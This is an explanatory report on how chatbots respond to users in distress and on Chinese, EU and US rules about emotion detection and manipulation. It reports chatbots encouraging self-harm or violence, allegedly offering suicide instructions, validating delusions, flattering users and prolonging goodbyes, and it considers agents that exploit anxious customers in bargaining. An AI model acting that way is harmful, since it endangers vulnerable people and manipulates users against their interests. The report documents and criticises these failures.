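| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or referred the user to other help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

A response could fall into more than one row. The chatbots often identified that someone was in pain but didn't reliably do what would keep that person safe, so a better estimate of the user's emotional state might have prevented only some of these failures. In the 1:40 a.m. conversation, an agent could correctly identify the user's despair and write a tender reply, yet never ask about suicide.

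The paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged users who wrote messages about violence. It mostly gives 33% of cases, but in one place it gives 17%, which is probably a mistake because it matches the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Either figure would be serious, but both are based on only 82 messages.

The study can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so it was certain to find plenty of delusional thinking. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people who talked to chatbots just as much without coming to harm received the same flattery. If they did, flattery alone couldn't explain what happened to these 19. Moore is careful about cause, saying in Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*,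 that chatbots seem to encourage the spirals "or at least play a role" in them.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Some of the reported cases ended in death. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, summarises three from 2025 in which the person had been talking to ChatGPT:

- A 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation that included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help write a note.
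- A 25-year-old man with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died in a confrontation with police that Morrin describes as a form of suicide. ChatGPT had claimed to be a woman whom OpenAI had killed, and had told him that he should be angry.
- A 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself. In conversations that he had shared online, ChatGPT at several points appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him.

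Lawsuits make similar claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from other activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A complaint presents one side's account and quotes the messages that best support it. A chat log can establish what the chatbot wrote, but whether that caused a death is a separate question, and a court may decide a case on legal grounds without answering it.

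Deaths among users can't by themselves show that a product is dangerous. If 800 million people used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 72,000 of them would still die by suicide each year at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000. Some of them would have written to the chatbot beforehand. People also don't normally report conversations that helped someone through a crisis.

The details of a case can still be informative, because a chatbot that helps with a suicide plan has failed whether or not the person would have died anyway. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. In its own 40-turn test, which Morrin describes, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable responses as a conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. These findings make it more plausible that a chatbot could respond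 well at first and badly after months, and they show that developers can reduce the problem.

Psychiatrists' records avoid some of the selection bias in news coverage. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of case notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. But these records cover only people who reach a clinician, and clinicians may not ask about chatbots. Morrin warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write much the same thing when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and some patients at the highest risk say the least.

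Morrin therefore proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, collect transcripts with patients' consent and link them to health records. Researchers could then track admissions, self-harm and changes in medication, and compare patients with similar people who used chatbots without trouble. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases that didn't end in harm. Without the borderline cases, researchers would keep studying only the worst outcomes and couldn't tell which early signs predict them.

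### From crisis conversations to customer service

Sharing conversations also carries risks. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had given anonymised conversation data to Loris, a for-profit company it had helped create. Loris used what it learned to build software that helps customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. Crisis Text Line held a stake in Loris and could expect a share of its revenue.

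Crisis Text Line pointed out that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the data sharing with Loris. But people in crisis are unlikely to read those terms closely. A few days after the report, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

The case shows that knowledge of how frightened or desperate people write can pass from a support service to a business that sells to shops. The person who writes to the support app at night could unknowingly help train the agent that later offers someone else €150 for a torn sofa. Removing names would partly protect that person's privacy, but it wouldn't limit what the buyer of the data could build. The case doesn't show that anyone used a texter's feelings against them, or that Loris's software, which was marketed as a way to make customer service more empathetic, pressed customers into worse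 deals.

Businesses already use both automated bargaining and emotion recognition. Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate terms with suppliers, and it reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers in a pilot, according to a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Call-centre software from Cogito analyses callers' voices and prompts human staff to adjust how they speak. Neither example shows an agent using a customer's emotional state to get a better price. Records from companion apps and general chatbots can't show whether shops do this, because the users weren't negotiating purchases.

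A customer couldn't easily find out either, since each customer sees only one offer. The shop could compare what its agent offers to anxious and calm customers, but it has little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could adapt the farewell audit by sending a shop's agent hundreds of refund requests for the same damaged sofa, varying only whether the customer sounds worried. If the worried customers consistently got lower offers or shorter deadlines, the agent would be responding to how they seemed to feel, whatever the company said about its design.

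## Laws and product rules on reading users' emotions

A shop has little reason to reveal that its agent treats anxious customers differently, so the law will probably have to require disclosure. Lawmakers disagree about whether reading emotions is a safeguard or a danger. China requires companies that offer AI companions to notice when users are in trouble. The European Union bans some emotion recognition at work and in education, and requires companies to disclose it in other settings. American states have passed rules of both kinds.

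### China's duty to notice distress

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules by article, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation.

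If providers find a user in an extreme emotional state, they must promptly generate calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The person who writes at 1:40 a.m. that nobody would notice either way probably reaches the first level, but not clearly the second. The app could comply by comforting the user and suggesting a helpline without asking about suicide, even though the user's answer would show whether the second level applies.

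When a provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the Measures require it to show a prominent reminder that the conversation comes from an AI. They also require a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text, this second reminder applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins' summary lists it among the measures for dependent users.

A timer is easy to enforce, but it measures session length rather than dependence. Someone who writes to a support app for 40 minutes on six nights a week uses it for four hours a week without triggering the timer. Reminding users that the chatbot is an AI may not help much either, because participants in the steering-vector trial became sadder about losing a chatbot they knew was an AI.

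The Measures also ban some uses of emotion. Providers may not pander to users and induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. This last rule applies directly to the agent's objective, but a company that rewards long conversations could say that dependence was never its goal.

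The rule on leaving is easier to check. When a user asks to exit, including by typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. A companion that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" would probably break this rule, and a regulator could test for this by repeating the farewell audit of De Freitas and colleagues.

Fines for violations are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. An order to suspend the service would cost a large company far more.

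### What changed after the draft

The authorities had published a draft in December 2025, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates into English. The final text is narrower in several respects and stricter in others:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction |
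| Reading users | Assess their emotions and degree of dependence | Identify risks to their safety |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over and the provider notifies a contact | The provider assists and notifies a contact |
| Inducing unreasonable decisions | Banned | Banned if it harms the user's lawful interests |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed for sensitive personal information |
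| Two-hour reminder | Take a break | Watch the time |
| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The change in the second row matters most for emotion modelling. The draft would have required providers to assess how users felt and how dependent they were, but the final text has no such general duty. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) still describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. That description is fair in practice, because a provider can't respond to extreme emotions it hasn't noticed, and its safety assessment must cover how it identifies users in extreme states. But a provider could now look only for signs of danger, without keeping a running record of every user's mood.

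### Why most bargaining agents fall outside

The Measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The shop's agent talks to the customer once about a torn sofa, so the ban on emotional manipulation probably doesn't cover its ten-minute offer. Even if it did, the shop could argue that accepting €150 in cash was a reasonable decision for someone with rent due on Friday.

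The boundary depends on what counts as emotional interaction. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises emotions, the results affect its output, and it has a "structured empathetic style".

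The shop's agent would meet the first two conditions because it infers anxiety and uses that to choose its offer. Its exchange with the customer would therefore count as an emotional interaction under Hong's test, but the final text also requires the interaction to be sustained. A companion that was warm to everyone without estimating how they felt would meet only the third condition and would not be covered. That would be a serious gap, because warmth increased attachment more than stored emotional records did in the steering-vector trial. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the final Measures still need clearer definitions.

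### What Europe counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or physical behaviour, such as their faces, voices, gestures or heart rates. The words of a message are not biometric data, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that infers anxiety only from what a customer writes.

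The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explicitly exclude inferring emotion from written text to describe an article's tone from the definition of emotion recognition, but include inferring it from the way someone types. The same reasoning applies to a chat, although the example concerns an article. If the shop's agent concluded that the customer was anxious from the message about rent, the rules on emotion recognition wouldn't apply, but they would if it drew that conclusion from the rhythm of the customer's typing.

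Three sets of rules depend on this definition or sit beside it, and they start at different times:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties to disclose AI chatbots and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

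The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the law's most consequential change. The new date covers stand-alone biometric systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The ban at work and in education reflects the power that employers and schools have over people. It allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor general stress or to look for burnout or depression. A company could break the law by giving its staff a support app that inferred depression from their voices, even if the company meant to help them. This ban would not cover an app that inferred depression from their written messages.

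The Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as prohibiting call centres from tracking employees' anger through their voices, but allow them to track customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with it.

The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify voice software that infers callers' emotions as high-risk, so this software will have to meet stricter requirements from December 2027. The draft also treats a smartwatch as high-risk if it infers its wearer's mood and shows it only to them. Text-based companions are not specifically high-risk, but those that read emotions from voice or video calls may be. The draft doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system could detect that a caller was exhausted without being classed as an emotion recognition system, even though an exhausted customer may settle for less.

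### What a European customer would learn

Since August, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell people about it before or when they are first exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest, for example, a message before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

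The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the company is analysing emotions. A caller who hears that software is analysing their emotions might assume it is meant to improve service, when the company is using it to decide how little to offer. Data protection law may separately require the company to disclose its purposes, and giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. The notice requirement still falls well short of Picard's proposal, because the company doesn't have to show anyone what it has inferred.

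The EU AI Act requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires disclosure of emotion recognition, but not when the estimates are based only on text, so people who type may not be told that a chatbot is estimating their emotions. This exempts most of the agents in the research on negotiation and support, which work from written messages. Other laws may still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system that falls outside the Act's bans can still be unlawful under the EU's general data protection law.

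### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation can apply to a text chat because it doesn't depend on biometric data. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The choice must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where the result is significant harm.

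Both bans apply if a system's objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour. A company therefore can't avoid them just because its agent learned a harmful tactic from its rewards without anyone intending it. This is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to accounts that require someone to have a hidden plan.

It would be hard to apply these bans to the €150 offer. Rent due on Friday might count as part of an economic situation, but losing €50 is probably not significant harm. According to ThePrint, the Commission's examples of prohibited practices include manipulative designs that push users into substantial financial commitments, but a small refund is not a substantial commitment. A regulator could still argue that using the same tactic on a million customers significantly harmed them as a group, since the ban on manipulation also covers groups.

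Older consumer law may suit the case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from trying to get an immediate decision by falsely claiming that terms are available only for a very limited time. If the shop would still pay €150 after ten minutes, its deadline might break that rule, and nobody would have to prove what the agent knew about the customer's feelings.

The case for applying the AI Act's bans is stronger for the support app, because keeping a suicidal person in conversation could contribute to grave harm. But a regulator would have to show that the app manipulated the user and impaired their decisions, which an app that only failed to notice despair would not have done. The Act also has no specific duty like China's to look for distress in a text conversation.

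### American states

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer those users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this every few hours.

California's SB 243, which took effect in early 2026, likewise requires companion chatbots to refer users at risk of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. When the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. Singer and Sheehan write that, on self-harm, California gives companies more freedom to choose their safeguards but lets injured users sue, while China sets more prescriptive rules and relies on supervision by officials. They note that neither approach has been tested at scale.

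Private lawsuits work better for some harms than for others. A family that obtains a chat log may be able to show that an app ignored a clear statement about suicide. The sofa customer would have much more trouble finding out that a calmer person had received €200. Both states' companion laws also exclude bots that a business uses only for customer service, so they wouldn't cover the refund.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from August 2025, prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, or conduct therapeutic conversations with them. Companies may not offer therapy through AI to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy is exempt.

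Together, these laws can produce odd results. A therapist in Illinois may not use software to spot despair in a client's messages, while a companion app in New York must look for suicidal statements. An app sold as therapy also faces restrictions in Illinois that one sold as a friend might avoid, even though a user could be in equal danger with either.

### How chatbots respond to signs of danger

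Chatbot companies began detecting distress before most of these rules took effect. In late 2025, Anthropic described a classifier, a small model that checks conversations with Claude for signs of suicidal thoughts and can show a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's. If its systems detected possible self-harm, a small trained team would review the situation and could contact the parents.

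OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. These percentages rate the system's replies and don't measure how many people in danger it misses or how many others it flags by mistake.

Those error rates matter more as the response becomes more intrusive. Suppose an app has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that finds 90% of these 1,500 people but wrongly flags one in 200 of the other users would produce 1,350 correct alerts and nearly 5,000 false ones.

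If the app shows a banner, 5,000 people see a helpline number they don't need, but if it calls emergency contacts, it frightens 5,000 families every week. Human reviewers could catch many of the mistakes, but they would have to read more than 6,000 people's private conversations.

Companies can also withdraw a feature instead of monitoring it. Xinhua reported in July that the Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features, but didn't say the new rules were the reason.

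### The privacy objection to mandatory detection

People often confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone they know to find out. A duty to look for despair subjects their most private messages to the closest scrutiny. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, raised a related objection to the Chinese draft. If a human suddenly takes over a conversation that the user thought was private, the shock could make the crisis worse.

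China dropped the mandatory takeover, but notifying an emergency contact can cause a similar shock. A user of the support app might have listed their sister when they registered, and might now be writing to the app because they can't face telling her. Users may also avoid words that they know will trigger a call.

One reply is that detection need not expose anything new, because the agent already has to process the message to answer it. Zhang Jiyu, a law and technology researcher at Renmin University of China, told Xinhua that systems could respond in proportion to the risk, sending supportive messages in ordinary cases and alerting designated contacts only in serious ones. Most users in distress would then never have their messages passed to another person.

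The reply is convincing when the agent uses an estimate once to choose a safer answer. It is weaker when the company stores the estimate, shows it to staff or sends it to a relative. China's Measures restrict sharing conversations with third parties and training on sensitive information, and they let users delete their chats. These protections would make an arrangement like the one between Crisis Text Line and Loris harder to set up without users' explicit consent, but they don't expressly stop a provider from using a crisis estimate elsewhere in its own service.

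The Commission's guidelines on emotion recognition at work set a stricter limit. An employer that relies on the medical or safety exception may not use the data for any other purpose, such as assessing performance. If the same limit applied to a support app, the company could use an estimate of a user's despair to show a helpline number, but not to time a subscription offer.
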